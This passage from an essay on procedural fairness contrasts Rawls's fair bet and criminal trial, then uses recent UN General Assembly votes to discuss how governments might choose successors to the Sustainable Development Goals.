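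Rawls distinguished procedures that make a result fair from those that only help people find a result that is fair on other grounds. A fair bet makes the result fair because there is no separate standard for who ought to win. A criminal trial does have a separate standard, which is whether the defendant committed the crime, so even a perfectly conducted trial can convict an innocent person. Choosing between the school and the clinic may be like the bet if neither is better. Deciding whether to maim Cal is like the trial, because no draw or ballot removes the reasons against it.

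Real procedures also give an advantage to people who know how to use them. The timing of a vote and who attends can matter as much as what governments value. On 15 December 2025, the UN General Assembly split 74 to 74 over an amendment to a resolution on disability rights, and after a long procedural dispute delegates postponed the matter by 76 votes to 75. Two days later, the Assembly deleted references to sexual orientation and gender identity from the resolution by adopting an amendment that a committee had already rejected, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts 35 Texts of Its Third Committee*.

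Governments will soon need a procedure for choosing what follows the Sustainable Development Goals. Formal talks begin in 2027, and votes on development have become routine. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves 12 draft resolutions on development* (2026) reports that nine of the 12 drafts went to a vote on 24 November 2026. If governments insist on consensus, any one of them can delay a new promise to end hunger. If they decide by majority, they can adopt goals that the outvoted governments ignore. If they adopt nothing, there will be no shared targets after the present deadline passes in 2030. That would suit governments that don't want others to measure their progress, and it would leave hungry people with one less promise to hold them to.
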